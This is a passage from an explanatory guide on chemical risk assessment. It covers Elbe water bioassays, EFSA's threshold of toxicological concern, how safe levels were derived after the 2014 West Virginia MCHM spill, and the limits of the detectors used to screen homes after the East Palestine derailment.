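Hommel, König and colleagues (2025), in *Following the Mixtures of Organic Micropollutants with In Vitro Bioassays*, applied this method to the Elbe, which flows from the Czech Republic through Germany to the North Sea. In summer 2023 they collected 133 water samples from the river, its tributaries, sewage treatment plants and the sea near its mouth. Along much of the German stretch, they sampled from a research ship that moved downstream with the current, testing nearly the same body of water each time so that differences between sites would not just reflect day-to-day changes.

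The team looked for 713 chemicals and measured 487 of them in at least one sample. Individual samples contained between 39 and 265 of them. The team also tested extracts on cells for four effects: activation of a receptor that responds to dioxins and similar chemicals, a response to oxidative stress (a kind of chemical damage), activation of the oestrogen receptor, and stunted growth of nerve cells. They did the iceberg calculation for all of these except oestrogen receptor activation.

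The 487 measured chemicals explained only 0.002 to 1.2 percent of the effects in surface water, even though measuring that many is very thorough by the standards of most investigations.

Part of the gap between the predicted and measured effects comes from a lack of toxicity data. The team had potency figures for only 74 to 92 of the 487 chemicals they had identified, depending on the effect, so the prediction left out more than 80 percent of them. Some of the unexplained effect may therefore come from chemicals that the team identified and measured. Breakdown products and chemicals below their detection limits are also likely contributors. Natural substances probably contribute too, since the predicted effect fell towards the sea as the pollutants became diluted, but the measured effect did not fall with it.

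A longer list of chemicals might not solve the problem. Hommel and colleagues estimate that the list would have to include hundreds or thousands more chemicals, and that someone would have to test the potency of each one found. Statisticians can estimate how many chemicals remain undetected, but that count would not show how potent they are.

The method can explain most of an effect when a few chemicals dominate. In industrial wastewater entering a treatment plant in Pardubice, Czech Republic, the identified chemicals explained 72 percent of the effect on nerve cells, and three of them accounted for 90 percent of that share.

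To judge whether the effects matter, the team compared them with effect-based trigger values. These are equivalent concentrations above which a mixture is likely to harm aquatic life, whatever chemicals it contains. The Elbe's surface water was below the trigger value for three of the four effects, and most of it had to be concentrated before it had a measurable effect on cells. The 1.2 percent alone does not show that the river contains harmful levels of unknown chemicals.

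The exception was the oestrogen effect, which exceeded its trigger value of 0.34 nanograms per litre in 14 percent of the surface water samples. The highest result was 1.07, about three times that value, and the team sees a possible threat to fish reproduction. The true share could be higher, because in 40 of the 133 samples the extract was so toxic to the cells that it hid any oestrogen effect.

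The unexplained share was a poor guide to danger in the Elbe. The three effects that were almost entirely unexplained all stayed below their trigger values. One other effect exceeded its value. According to earlier research that Hommel and colleagues cite, predictions of this effect from measured chemicals usually agree well with cell tests, because a few potent hormones cause most of it.

The trigger values are meant to protect aquatic life, not people who drink the water, and the one for nerve cells is provisional. A sample below all four could still contain a chemical that causes harm in a way none of them covers.

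### Plastics, food and blood

Two studies from 2026 show how much the explained share varies. For *Source or Sink*, Rummel, Rojo-Nieto and colleagues (2026) collected 16 plastic items from the North Pacific, including buoys, eel traps and food containers, and bought 10 matching new products. They tested extracts for the dioxin-type effect and oxidative stress.

| Study | Material | Chemicals measured | Share of effect explained |
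|---|---|---|---|
| Hommel and colleagues | Elbe surface water | 487 | 0.002–1.2% |
| Escher and colleagues | Water, fish, milk and human blood | 24 | 10% for one effect, under 1% for the others |
| Rummel and colleagues | New and sea-weathered plastics | More than 260 | Under 0.1% to 98% |

The measured chemicals explained 98 percent of the dioxin-type effect for a black food tray found at sea, but less than 0.1 percent for 10 of the 26 plastic items. The main causes of that effect across the plastics were polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a well-studied group of chemicals from crude oil and combustion. For oxidative stress, the highest explained share was 55 percent, for a buoy, and most items were below 1 percent. An investigator therefore cannot assume that an explained share also applies to a similar product, or to a different test on the same product.

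Escher and colleagues ran 22 tests on their extracts and, for a few of them, calculated how much of the measured effect the identified chemicals explained. The share was highest, at 10 percent, for blocking the male hormone receptor. Some of the unexplained effect in fish, milk and blood probably comes from natural substances, such as the body's own hormones and fatty acids, which the extraction cannot separate from pollutants.

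They conclude that the water and food samples pose no immediate health risk at these average levels of contamination. Drinking water stayed below all its trigger values, while fish and milk slightly exceeded three of theirs. This conclusion is less reassuring than the one for the Elbe. The team derived the trigger values for food from the safe levels of the same 24 chemicals that explain so little of the effect, and calls the values preliminary. It also pooled samples from up to ten countries, so averaging could have masked a few heavily contaminated ones. No trigger values exist yet for blood.

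The explained share differs from coverage, the *c* in the workshop formula. A low share suggests that a list of chemicals misses most of what affects the cells. The cell test can raise coverage because it responds to unlisted chemicals that cause the effect it measures. If the consultant's list covers 60 percent of the plausible hazards and cell tests would cover half of the rest, adding the tests would raise coverage from 0.6 to 0.8. With a 20 percent probability of a hazard before testing, the lowest probability that negative results could reach would fall from 9.1 to 4.8 percent.

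### A threshold for untested chemicals

Sometimes chemists can name a substance but find no toxicity studies of it. If people take in very little, assessors can use the threshold of toxicological concern, a daily dose so small that harm is unlikely even from an untested substance. *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) sets out the rules that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) follows.

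Most of the thresholds come from a 1996 analysis of 613 chemicals that researchers had already tested on animals, with 2,941 no-effect doses among them. A no-effect dose is the highest dose in a study at which no harmful effect was observed. The analysts worked as follows:

1. They took the lowest relevant no-effect dose for each chemical, based on the most sensitive species, sex and type of harm. If it came from a shorter study, they divided it by 3.
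2. They sorted the chemicals into three "Cramer classes", using 33 questions that mostly concern chemical structure. Class I has simple structures that the body breaks down efficiently, Class III has structures that give no strong reason to presume safety, and Class II lies in between. The classes contained 137, 28 and 448 chemicals, from I to III.
3. In each class, they found the dose that was lower than the no-effect doses of 95 percent of the chemicals.
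4. They divided that dose by 100, the usual uncertainty factor for applying animal results to people.

In Class III, the dose in step 3 was 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, so the threshold is 1.5 micrograms. Other researchers later added two stricter thresholds. One applies to organophosphates and carbamates, which include many insecticides. The other applies to substances that may damage DNA and comes from a separate database of cancer studies.

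| Type of substance | Threshold (µg per kg body weight per day) | For a 60 kg adult (µg per day) |
|---|---|---|
| May damage DNA or cause cancer by doing so | 0.0025 | 0.15 |
| Organophosphates and carbamates | 0.3 | 18 |
| Cramer Class III | 1.5 | 90 |
| Cramer Class II | 9 | 540 |
| Cramer Class I | 30 | 1,800 |

EFSA considers the probability of harm low below the relevant threshold, though it is not zero. About 22 of the 448 chemicals in Class III had no-effect doses below the dose used in step 3, so a substance like them would have a safety margin of less than 100. Above the threshold, assessors need another method, such as a study of the substance itself.

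*Application of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern (TTC) in Food Safety* (Serafimova, Coja and Kass, 2021) describes a later check on 329 chemicals from EFSA's database. For Class III, the check gave 87 micrograms a day, close to the original 90. For Class I, it gave 1,000 (confidence interval 187 to 2,190), compared with the original 1,800. Serafimova, Coja and Kass, two of whom work for EFSA, regard both thresholds as confirmed, but the evidence for Class I is clearly weaker.

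Metals, other inorganic substances, proteins, nanomaterials, radioactive substances and organosilicon compounds are excluded altogether because the database did not represent them. Steroids, substances that build up in the body (such as dioxins) and certain very potent carcinogens, including aflatoxin-like and N-nitroso compounds, are also excluded because they are too potent or behave unusually. EFSA sometimes revises the list, and it readmitted hydrazines after finding that only 2 of 57 would carry a cancer risk above one in a million at the strictest threshold.

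### When the signal has no name

The method normally requires a known chemical structure. Without one, an assessor cannot answer the 33 questions, tell whether the substance is excluded, or determine which threshold applies. The method therefore cannot be applied to an unidentified signal from non-targeted analysis.

EFSA's guidance allows case-by-case exceptions for mixtures that chemists have only partly identified. The assessor must have enough information to confirm that the mixture contains nothing from the excluded groups. The assessor then treats all unknown components as if they could damage DNA, adds up their amounts, and compares the total with 0.0025 micrograms. If there is evidence that the mixture contains no DNA-damaging substances, organophosphates or carbamates, the assessor may instead use the Class III value, which is 600 times higher.

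For a 60-kilogram adult who drinks two litres of water a day, the limit for all the unknown substances together would be 75 nanograms per litre under the strict value and 45,000 under the Class III value. For comparison, caffeine alone reached 710 nanograms per litre in one tributary of the Elbe.

The strict value is cautious about toxicity, but using it still requires knowing that the unnamed substance is not in an excluded group and how much of it is present. Both are hard to establish. Targeted analysis can help with the first, by testing specifically for metals, dioxins and other members of the excluded groups. Without a pure sample for comparison, the chemist can only estimate the amount, because equal amounts of two chemicals can give signals of very different strength.

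EFSA already applies the strict value, 0.0025 micrograms per kilogram per day, to recycled plastic for food packaging. It assumes that used bottles may contain unidentified contaminants, treats these as DNA-damaging, and checks whether recycling removes enough of them to keep people's intake below that value. Kato and Conte-Junior suggest that combining chemical analysis with tests for DNA damage could justify using the Class III value for unknown substances from packaging.

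Some descriptions of the method make it sound more permissive than it is. *Recent Trends and Challenges on the Non-Targeted Analysis and Risk Assessment*, a review of substances that migrate from plastics, includes in Class III any substance that assessors cannot confidently place in the other two classes, and calls 1.5 micrograms the most conservative threshold. That is the lowest of the three Cramer values, but two other thresholds are stricter. An investigator who put an unidentified signal straight into Class III would be assuming, without knowing, that the substance behind it does not damage DNA.

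The workshop's consultant cannot use any of these thresholds for the fumes because EFSA's guidance covers only substances that people swallow. Researchers have proposed versions for inhaled substances, but the consultant would also need to know what the withheld ingredient is to use them. Once the supplier names it, the consultant can look for studies of its toxicity, but may find very few.

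## Setting a safe level when few toxicity studies exist

Toxicologists can set a safe level from a single animal study by dividing its no-effect dose by uncertainty factors, which allow for what the study left out. After a chemical spill in West Virginia in 2014, two groups of experts did this with the same four-week rat study, and one group's level was about eight times the other's. Government scientists later tested the spilled chemicals much more thoroughly, so the emergency estimates can be compared with better evidence.

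### From a dose in rats to a level in water

For drinking water, the calculation has two steps:

reference dose = no-effect dose ÷ uncertainty factor

safe level = reference dose × body weight ÷ water drunk per day

The reference dose is the daily amount, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that people can take in without appreciable risk. The second step converts this dose into a concentration. One milligram per litre of water is one part per million (ppm), or 1,000 parts per billion (ppb).

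The uncertainty factor is usually the product of several smaller ones. Denison and McPartland (2014), in *CDC finally describes its derivation of “safe” level in WV spill*, explain the three that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used in West Virginia:

- a factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive to the chemical than rats
- a factor of 10 because some people, such as infants and the elderly, may be more sensitive than others
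- a factor of 10 because few studies exist, and an effect that nobody has studied may occur at a much lower dose than the effects already known

Multiplied together, these safety factors come to 1,000. Assessors sometimes multiply by a further 10 if even the lowest dose tested caused harm, or if people will be exposed for much longer than the animals were.

ATSDR sets its "minimal risk levels" in a similar way. In its June 2026 list, it divides by 30 for breathing acetone briefly, but by 1,000 for swallowing the pesticide aldrin (ATSDR, 2026). A larger factor usually means that assessors know less about a chemical, so the factor's size is a poor measure of how protective they have been.

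Denison and McPartland, who worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, call the three numbers "reality factors". If people are ten times as sensitive as rats, dividing by 10 only corrects for that and leaves no margin. Few chemicals are likely to need all three corrections in full, so dividing by 1,000 will often leave some margin, but nobody knows in advance which chemicals will need all three.

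### The spill and the first safe level

On 9 January 2014, about 10,000 gallons of a coal-washing liquid leaked from a tank owned by Freedom Industries into the Elk River. The liquid entered the water supply of about 300,000 people in and around Charleston. Its main ingredient was 4-methylcyclohexanemethanol (MCHM), which smells of liquorice. Officials told residents to use their tap water only for flushing toilets, and the ban on other uses lasted four to ten days.

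The CDC calculated a safe level of 1 ppm that same evening. *A full month after West Virginia spill, many questions linger* (Denison, 2014) reports that the agency had only one toxicity figure, a median lethal dose (the dose that kills half the animals) from the manufacturer's safety data sheet. The Environmental Defense Fund (2014) inferred an overall factor of 825 (10 × 10 × 8.25) from officials' first description. It also reported a toxicologist's objection that the calculation converted a dose per kilogram directly to a concentration in water, without accounting for body weight or how much people drink.

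The CDC then learned of a 1990 Eastman Kodak study, which gave a no-effect dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram per day in rats over four weeks. According to the non-profit group Toxicology Excellence for Risk Assessment (2019), the CDC recalculated the level by dividing this dose by 1,000 and assuming a 10-kilogram child who drinks a litre a day. The result was again 1 ppm. The CDC had little room to steer the result towards its earlier figure, because it was following a published US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) method with common assumptions.

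### What ten rats can show

*Report of Expert Panel Review of Screening Levels for Exposure to Chemicals* (Dourson, Ezra and colleagues, 2014) describes the Eastman study in detail. Researchers gave groups of five male and five female rats 0, 25, 100 or 400 milligrams of MCHM per kilogram of body weight through a stomach tube, five days a week. At 400 milligrams, the females had mild anaemia and both sexes showed signs of liver and kidney damage. Eastman judged 100 milligrams to be the no-effect dose.

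A no-effect dose is always one of the doses that the researchers happened to choose. If Eastman was right, harm could begin anywhere between 100 and 400. It could also begin below 100, because a group of ten rats can easily miss an uncommon effect. At 400, four of the ten rats had kidney damage visible under a microscope. Suppose the risk fell in proportion to the dose, so that 100 would damage the kidneys of one rat in ten. The chance of seeing no damaged kidneys would then be 0.9 multiplied by itself once for each rat:

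| Rats in the group | Chance of seeing no damage |
|---|---|
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 25 | 7% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

Small groups also hide changes in weight or blood chemistry, because healthy rats differ from one another. A real change can be too small to stand out from that variation, and the researchers may then record no effect.

The choice of doses matters as much as the number of animals. The tank also held propylene glycol phenyl ether (PPH), for which Dourson and colleagues considered three studies in the same strain of rat, with no-effect doses of 40, 114 and 146. In the first study the next dose up was 160, so all the results would fit if harm began anywhere between 146 and 160. Dourson and colleagues thought the three figures differed mainly because the researchers had chosen different doses.

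A study can also suggest harm where there is none. At the lowest dose of MCHM, 25 milligrams, male rats had significantly heavier kidneys than untreated males. If this was harm, the study did not find a no-effect dose, and Denison calculates that the safe level would have to fall 40-fold, with a factor of four for the lower dose and a factor of ten because even that dose was harmful. Dourson, who chaired the expert panel, disagreed. The increase did not grow with the dose, no tissue damage accompanied it, and a study that makes many more than 20 comparisons will usually produce a few statistically significant differences by chance.

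That is a good argument, but the panel could not check it against the raw data. During its meeting, the panel asked Eastman for the results for each animal and did not get them. Two members also thought the study report gave too little detail about the 100-milligram group to judge whether those animals were unaffected.

### How two groups reached different levels

The panel of five experts met in Charleston on 31 March 2014. It began with the same study and the same no-effect dose as the CDC, and recommended a level of 120 ppb:

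| Step | CDC | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| No-effect dose (mg/kg per day) | 100 | 100 |
| Adjustment for days without dosing | None | × 21/29 = 72 |
| Uncertainty factor | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reference dose (mg/kg per day) | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Water drunk per kg of body weight | 0.1 litres | 0.285 litres |
| Concentration before allowing for other routes | 1 mg/litre | 0.25 mg/litre |
| Share of the dose allotted to drinking | All | Half |
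| Safe level | 1,000 ppb | 120 ppb |

The gap is about eightfold, the product of three choices: a factor of about 1.4 for the days without dosing, 2.85 for the amount of water, and 2 for other routes of exposure. The uncertainty factors, which attracted most of the public criticism, contribute nothing to it.

The first adjustment accounts for the rats receiving only 21 doses in 29 days, while people drink every day. The second replaces the CDC's one-year-old child with a baby aged one to three months whose parents mix formula with tap water. Such babies drink more for their weight than anyone else, and the panel used the intake that only 5 percent of them exceed. The third reserves half the permitted dose for MCHM that people breathe in or absorb through the skin while washing.

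Using the baby's intake is the best-supported choice, because it rests on data about how much babies drink. At 1 ppm, a baby drinking 0.285 litres per kilogram would take in 0.285 milligrams per kilogram, nearly three times the CDC's own reference dose. Halving the level to allow for other routes of exposure is more of a judgement, since nobody knew how much MCHM people were inhaling. In practice, such reductions range from none for short exposures to 80 percent. The panel also tried scaling the rats' dose to human body size, as some agencies do, but this hardly changed the reference dose.

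Dourson and colleagues wrote that the CDC had used traditional methods and reasonable assumptions, and that their own conclusions were "not incompatible" with its values. For some homes, however, the two levels would have led to opposite judgments about whether the water was safe. The National Toxicology Program (NTP), a US government programme that tests chemicals for toxicity, reported in 2020 that tap water contained up to 420 ppb before residents flushed their pipes. That is less than half the CDC's level but 3.5 times the panel's. Treated water reached 2,400 ppb, above both levels.

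By mid-February the choice mattered much less. Tests in ten homes found MCHM in all of them, but at no more than 6.1 ppb. At the end of that month the state adopted a stricter threshold of 10 ppb, and the governor's proclamation did not explain where the number came from.

### The second mixture

Thirteen days after the leak, around 22 January, it emerged that about 7 percent of the tank's contents had been a second product, a mixture of mostly PPH and the related dipropylene glycol phenyl ether (DiPPH). Until then, officials had been judging the water by a safe level for MCHM alone.

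The CDC set a level of 1,200 ppb for PPH and said it would also protect people from DiPPH. The panel later recommended 880 ppb for PPH and 260 ppb for DiPPH. It based both levels on the no-effect dose of 146 for PPH, because the two chemicals have similar structures. It divided that dose by 300 for PPH, which had better studies, and by 1,000 for DiPPH.

Two samples of treated water from 10 January contained 10 and 11 ppb of PPH, about one-eightieth of the panel's level for PPH. Five times as much DiPPH would still have been only about a fifth of the panel's level for DiPPH. The panel thought it reasonable to add up the toxicity of the components, and on these figures the second product would have added little to the risk from MCHM. Officials could not have known this before the disclosure.

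The Eastman study also did not test all the chemicals in the first product. Its rats received nearly pure MCHM, while the leaked product, crude MCHM, contained several others. The panel assumed that the crude form was about as toxic as the pure one.

### The symptoms

Within two weeks of the spill, nearly 600 people went to emergency departments with symptoms they connected to it, and hospitals admitted 13 of them, according to Manuel (2014) in *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication*. In a survey of 498 households, 159 reported a related illness, such as a rash, nausea, headache or sore eyes. *Self-Reported Household Impacts of Large-Scale Chemical Contamination of the Public Water Supply* calls the event the largest reported outbreak of acute illness from chemically contaminated water in recent US history.

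The cause of these illnesses is uncertain. The Associated Press (2014) reported that health officials who reviewed the emergency patients' records found symptoms consistent with exposure but did not attribute them to the chemical. Rashes and nausea are common in any winter, and a strong smell and alarming news could lead people to connect ordinary illnesses to the water. However, Dourson and colleagues noted a second rise in reported symptoms at about the time residents were flushing their pipes, though they had no data on whether the people who fell ill were the ones flushing.

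Based on the rat study, no one would have predicted illness from drinking the water. Even at 2.4 ppm, a small child would have taken in about 0.24 milligrams per kilogram a day, about 1/400 of the rats' no-effect dose. But the study did not test vapour or skin contact. Purdue University (2015) announced research concluding that the official flushing instructions did not account for the danger of inhaling MCHM and that residents became ill after following them.

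The National Toxicology Program's *NTP Research Report on the Preliminary Evaluation of 4-Methylcyclohexylmethanol* (2024) offers some reassurance about MCHM vapour. Researchers exposed human airway cells to the vapour for six hours at 90 to 900 times the estimated concentration in residents' showers and saw no inflammation or harm to the cells. Much higher concentrations did damage the cells, so the test could detect harm. However, it covered only a single exposure, and a test on isolated cells cannot show whether the vapour causes dizziness or headaches.

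The spill may have affected some groups more than others. Nye (2020), in *The 2014 West Virginia Elk River Chemical Leak*, a doctoral dissertation on emergency patients, found that the spill disproportionately affected the respiratory health of low-income Black residents. A single safe level accounts for such differences only if the factor for variation between people is large enough.

### What later studies found

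In July 2014 the CDC and ATSDR asked NTP to study the spilled chemicals. The biggest gap in knowledge concerned pregnancy. A week into the response, the CDC had suggested that pregnant women avoid the water until laboratories could no longer detect MCHM in it. According to Insurance Journal's *New Health Warning Raises Concern in West Virginia Over Chemical Spill* (2014), a CDC official said the agency knew of no studies focusing on cancer or reproductive effects.

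NTP gave groups of 25 female rats MCHM every day for most of pregnancy. The table shows the results:

| Daily dose (mg/kg) | Average fetal weight | Fetuses with skeletal malformations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.14 g | 1.0% |
| 50 | 5.16 g | 1.1% |
| 100 | 5.14 g | 2.2% |
| 200 | 4.98 g | 2.8% |
| 400 | 4.39 g | 15.8% |

The National Toxicology Program's *NTP Research Program on Chemicals Spilled into the Elk River* (2016) reported lower fetal weights at both 200 and 400 milligrams. In its final report of 2020, NTP attributed only the 15 percent drop at 400 milligrams to MCHM. Fetuses were 3 percent lighter at 200 milligrams, a difference that could be due to chance, and NTP made 200 the no-effect dose for the fetus. It found "clear evidence" that MCHM harms development in rats, but only at the highest dose.

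The mothers were more sensitive. At 100 milligrams and above they had less protein in their blood, so the National Toxicology Program (NTP) put their no-effect dose at 50. The CDC had treated 100 milligrams as a no-effect dose, but it had an effect in this study, which used larger groups. These rats were also pregnant and received MCHM every day, so group size may not be the only reason for the difference. NTP considered the change minimal and did not expect it to affect the fetus.

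Using 50 in the CDC's calculation would give 0.5 ppm if nothing else changed. But an assessor who had a pregnancy study might reduce the factor for missing studies from 10 to 3, which would give about 1.7 ppm. The same two calculations with the panel's choices would give about 90 and 290 ppb. In both cases, the new evidence changes each group's level by less than a factor of three, so the gap between them remains.

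Other tests produced a few warnings:

- Dimethyl 1,4-cyclohexanedicarboxylate, a minor ingredient that makes up about 1 percent of crude MCHM, caused mutations in bacteria. It also caused malformations in zebrafish at 13 ppm, probably far more than the water contained.
- MCHM changed how young zebrafish moved in response to light. NTP's 2016 summary put this at about 11 ppm, but its 2020 report cites effects from about 4.5 ppm, less than twice the highest concentration in treated water.
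- MCHM altered the activity of genes in rats' livers at doses as low as 6 milligrams per kilogram, about 60 times what a child would take in at 1 ppm.

NTP concluded that its results supported the CDC's levels for MCHM and PPH, and that water at or below those levels was unlikely to harm health. It estimated that a pregnant woman drinking water at 1 ppm would take in 0.04 milligrams per kilogram a day, less than a thousandth of either no-effect dose in pregnant rats. The National Toxicology Program's *West Virginia Chemical Spill* also reports that an analysis of birth certificates found no meaningful differences in birth weight associated with the timing of the spill.

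This is good evidence about short exposures to MCHM by mouth. The evidence about the ingredient that caused mutations is weaker, because tests on bacteria can show that a chemical damages DNA but not how much of it would endanger people. Long-term effects are also uncertain. The Associated Press (2016) reported that an investigator for the US Chemical Safety Board said little was known about them, though there had been no reports of lasting illness among the emergency patients.

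### Was the CDC's conclusion justified at the time?

After NTP published its results, Denison argued in *We appear to have gotten lucky* that officials had been lucky rather than right. He later said the phrase may have been a poor choice, given what residents had been through, but stood by his point that officials had been "flying blind".

He was right about the first evening, because a lethal dose is a poor guide to the smallest harmful dose. Some chemicals cause lasting damage at a tiny fraction of the dose that kills. For MCHM the two doses were fairly close. The median lethal dose for female rats is 884 milligrams per kilogram, and clear signs of organ damage appeared at 400. The CDC could not have known this on 9 January, and with a different chemical the same reasoning could have produced a "safe" level that was dangerous.

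The recalculated level had a better basis because it used a repeated-dose study, a standard method, and a factor of 10 for missing studies. When NTP filled the most worrying gap, the no-effect dose in pregnant rats fell by half, well within the factor of 10. However, one good outcome is weak evidence that the method is reliable. If the method set too lax a level for one chemical in five, it would still have had an 80 percent chance of getting MCHM right.

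Denison also thought the CDC was using that one factor to cover too much: the missing pregnancy studies, the untested ingredients, inhalation, and exposure lasting longer than four weeks. He pointed out that the EPA often applies separate factors for some of these, 10 for longer exposure and 5 for other routes. Applying both would have lowered the level from 1,000 to 20 ppb. The panel made an allowance for other routes but considered a four-week study adequate for exposures of up to about three months.

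Denison would have preferred the CDC to set no level and instead tell people to avoid the water until laboratories could no longer detect MCHM, which in practice meant below 10 ppb. A panel member said that Israel similarly keeps a contaminated source closed until the chemical is gone if no recognised limit exists, but would use the CDC's method if it could not close the source. Such a rule would have been costly in West Virginia, where a preliminary estimate put local businesses' losses in the first month at more than $61 million. A minority of samples still contained detectable MCHM a month after the spill, so many households would have gone much longer without water for washing.

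Given those consequences, a provisional level was defensible, and would have been more so if officials had recommended bottled water for pregnant women and for babies' formula from the start. The way officials described the level was much harder to defend. One CDC official told residents "you can use your water however you like", and said that the factor of 1,000 would prevent any harm. In testimony published by the House Transportation Committee (2014), the state's health bureau called 1 ppm "very conservative". But in January a different CDC official had admitted that it was "almost as if we're learning as we go", as Mistich reported for West Virginia's public broadcaster.

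The advice to pregnant women was misleading in a different way. The West Virginia Bureau for Public Health's *Frequently Asked Questions Consumption of Water by Pregnant Women* told them that "no known studies" showed harm to the fetus below 1 ppm, which was true only because nobody had done such a study.

Rahul Gupta, who ran the largest local health department, was more candid. In GBH's *Weeks Later, More Questions Than Answers in W.Va. Chemical Spill* (2014), he said there was no way to know the safe levels at that point. The CDC's Vikas Kapil later conceded much of the criticism. In an interview excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *CDC: Pregnant Women Should Have Been Warned About Water Sooner*, he said that residents should have heard more clearly that 1 ppm was not a "bright line" between safe and unsafe water, and that the warning to pregnant women could have come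 sooner.

Residents also had reason to distrust the assurances because they could smell crude MCHM in water that had tested clear. Many laboratories reported anything below 10 ppb as "not detected", but trained testers could recognise the smell at 2.2 ppb and found it objectionable at 4 ppb.

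## Checking that the test could have detected a harmful amount

The laboratories in West Virginia could detect MCHM well below even the stricter safe level. Before relying on a negative result from any method, an investigator should check that the smallest amount the method can detect is below the safe level. After a train derailment in Ohio in 2023, officials and contractors screened about 630 homes with detectors that could not detect one of the main chemicals spilled at its safe level.

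### Detection, quantification and reporting limits

Instruments rarely read exactly zero, even in clean air. Their readings scatter around zero, and a chemist has to decide how high a reading must be to count as a detection. One common convention measures the scatter by its standard deviation and sets these limits:

- **Detection limit:** about 3.3 standard deviations. The chemist counts any reading above 1.6 standard deviations as a detection. Clean samples exceed that 5 percent of the time, and samples at the detection limit exceed it 95 percent of the time.
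- **Quantification limit:** the smallest amount the method can measure with acceptable accuracy, often 10 standard deviations. Between the two limits, the chemist can say that the substance is present but only roughly how much there is.
- **Reporting limit:** the level below which the laboratory gives no number. The laboratory or its client chooses it, usually at or above the quantification limit.

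If the standard deviation is 1 ppb, the detection limit is 3.3 ppb and the quantification limit is 10 ppb. The method would miss the substance in a sample containing 1.6 ppb about half the time. The detection probability, *d* in the workshop formula, therefore depends on how much of the substance is present, and the relevant value is the probability at the safe level.

British and Dutch occupational hygienists, who measure workers' exposure, use the working rule that the quantification limit should be less than a tenth of the exposure limit. If the exposure limit for the workshop's named ingredient were 50 ppm, the laboratory would need to measure it accurately down to 5 ppm. The margin matters because exposure just under the limit one day may be over it the next.

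### Positive controls

A stated detection limit may not hold under field conditions. A positive control tests the method on a known amount of the substance. For example, the workshop's consultant could ask a chemist to load an unused air sampler with the named ingredient and send it to the laboratory with the six real ones. If the laboratory found none of the ingredient in the loaded sampler, the consultant could not rely on a negative result from the other six.

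The known amount used to check a test should be close to the safe level. Technicians often check handheld detectors with a "bump test", feeding them gas of a known concentration to see whether they still read correctly. A detector that passes with 10 ppm of one gas may still miss 0.05 ppm of another.

Investigators can also check a laboratory's work by sending parts of each sample to different laboratories. This exposed a problem with groundwater tests in East Palestine, the site of the Ohio derailment. According to The Business Journal's *EPA finds altered groundwater data in East Palestine*, the EPA noticed that one laboratory's results did not match those from others. In February 2026 a contractor told the agency that the laboratory had altered its measurements.

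### Recording and analysing results below the limit

If a laboratory's detection limit is 10 ppb, it should record a result below that limit as "less than 10 ppb". If it writes "0" or leaves the cell blank, nobody can later compare the limit with a safe level.

These results also make averages uncertain. Suppose seven of ten samples are below 10 ppb and the others contain 12, 15 and 23 ppb. If the seven contained nothing, the average would be 5 ppb. If they were all just under 10 ppb, it would be almost 12. The average is acceptable in both cases if the safe level is 20 ppb, but if the safe level is 8 ppb, we can't tell from these data whether it is acceptable.

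A common shortcut is to count each result below the limit as half the limit, which here gives 8.5 ppb. This figure is less precise than it looks because it depends on a guess about seven of the ten samples. Statisticians prefer to fit a distribution using both the measured values and the number of results below the limit, but this works poorly when there are few measured values. If every result is below the limit, the data show only that the average is below it too.

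### Screening homes in East Palestine

On the evening of 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in the village of East Palestine, Ohio, near the Pennsylvania border. *Results of Inquiry into the East Palestine Derailment*, a memorandum from the EPA's inspector general's office, reports that about 50 of the train's 150 cars derailed and that 20 of the affected cars contained hazardous materials. Some of them burned or spilled their contents. On 6 February the railway company burned the vinyl chloride in five cars to prevent a possible explosion (Joseph, 2023).

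Another of the spilled chemicals was butyl acrylate, a strong-smelling liquid used in paints and sealants. It irritates the eyes, nose and throat, and can make people allergic to later exposures. Goodman's CNN investigation, *People in East Palestine were told their homes were clear of toxins*, describes how officials dealt with it. They lifted the evacuation order on 8 February and began offering to screen the air in homes that evening. By April, technicians from the EPA and CTEH, a consulting firm working for Norfolk Southern, had visited about 630 homes. In most cases they detected nothing above 100 ppb.

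They used photoionization detectors, which shine ultraviolet light on the air. The light knocks electrons off some molecules, producing a current that rises with their concentration. The detectors cannot tell one chemical from another, but they give results immediately, while laboratory samples usually take at least a day or two. *Performance Assessment for the Monitoring of Butyl Acrylate and Vinyl Chloride* (2023), a report by Unified Command, the joint group that ran the response, explains that technicians generally calibrated the detectors with a different gas, isobutylene, so users multiply the reading by 1.6 to estimate butyl acrylate. The lowest reading on some models was 0.1 ppm, equivalent to 0.16 ppm (160 ppb) of butyl acrylate, which is probably the origin of the 160 ppb detection limit that officials cited.

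The safe level changed several times, according to Goodman:

| Date in 2023 | Level for butyl acrylate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | 3,300 ppb for two weeks | ATSDR proposed it |
| 9 February | 50 ppb for two weeks | ATSDR proposed it, but the response team rejected it |
| After the rejection | 330 ppb | The response team used it to screen homes |
| April | 20 ppb for two weeks to a year | The EPA adopted it, with the screening almost finished |

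CTEH said in its air testing plan that it rejected 50 ppb because the detectors could not detect butyl acrylate below about 160 ppb. The limits of the equipment therefore helped determine the level used to judge the air. It would have been better to choose the safe level first and then find a method that could measure it.

On 10 March, officials learned that the detectors were not sensitive enough for the 20 ppb level. E&E News obtained drafts of a public statement that Pennsylvania's health department had prepared. One draft gave both figures, 160 and 20 ppb, and stated that "no data was available" to determine whether returning residents had been exposed to more than 20 ppb. The final statement, which Unified Command (2023) issued on 31 March, omitted both numbers and said that some devices "may not be sensitive enough" to detect low levels.

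The draft was right about the screening data. The detector would probably have found nothing in a home with 100 ppb of butyl acrylate, five times the intermediate-exposure level of 20 ppb, just as in a clean home. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and screening more homes could not improve it. The negative results also did not show that anyone had been exposed above 20 ppb.

### Testing the detectors afterwards

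Staff of the EPA's mobile laboratory fed 50 ppb of butyl acrylate to one of the detectors, which did not respond. A second detector gave similar results. In May 2023, a task force that included CTEH and EPA staff tested five detector models more thoroughly:

- **At 22 ppb**, the more sensitive models were unlikely or unable to respond.
- **At 50 ppb**, the task force could not draw a conclusion.
- **At 200 ppb**, four of the five models responded, and the result for the fifth was unclear.
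- **At about 1,000 to 2,000 ppb and above**, the readings were reasonably accurate.

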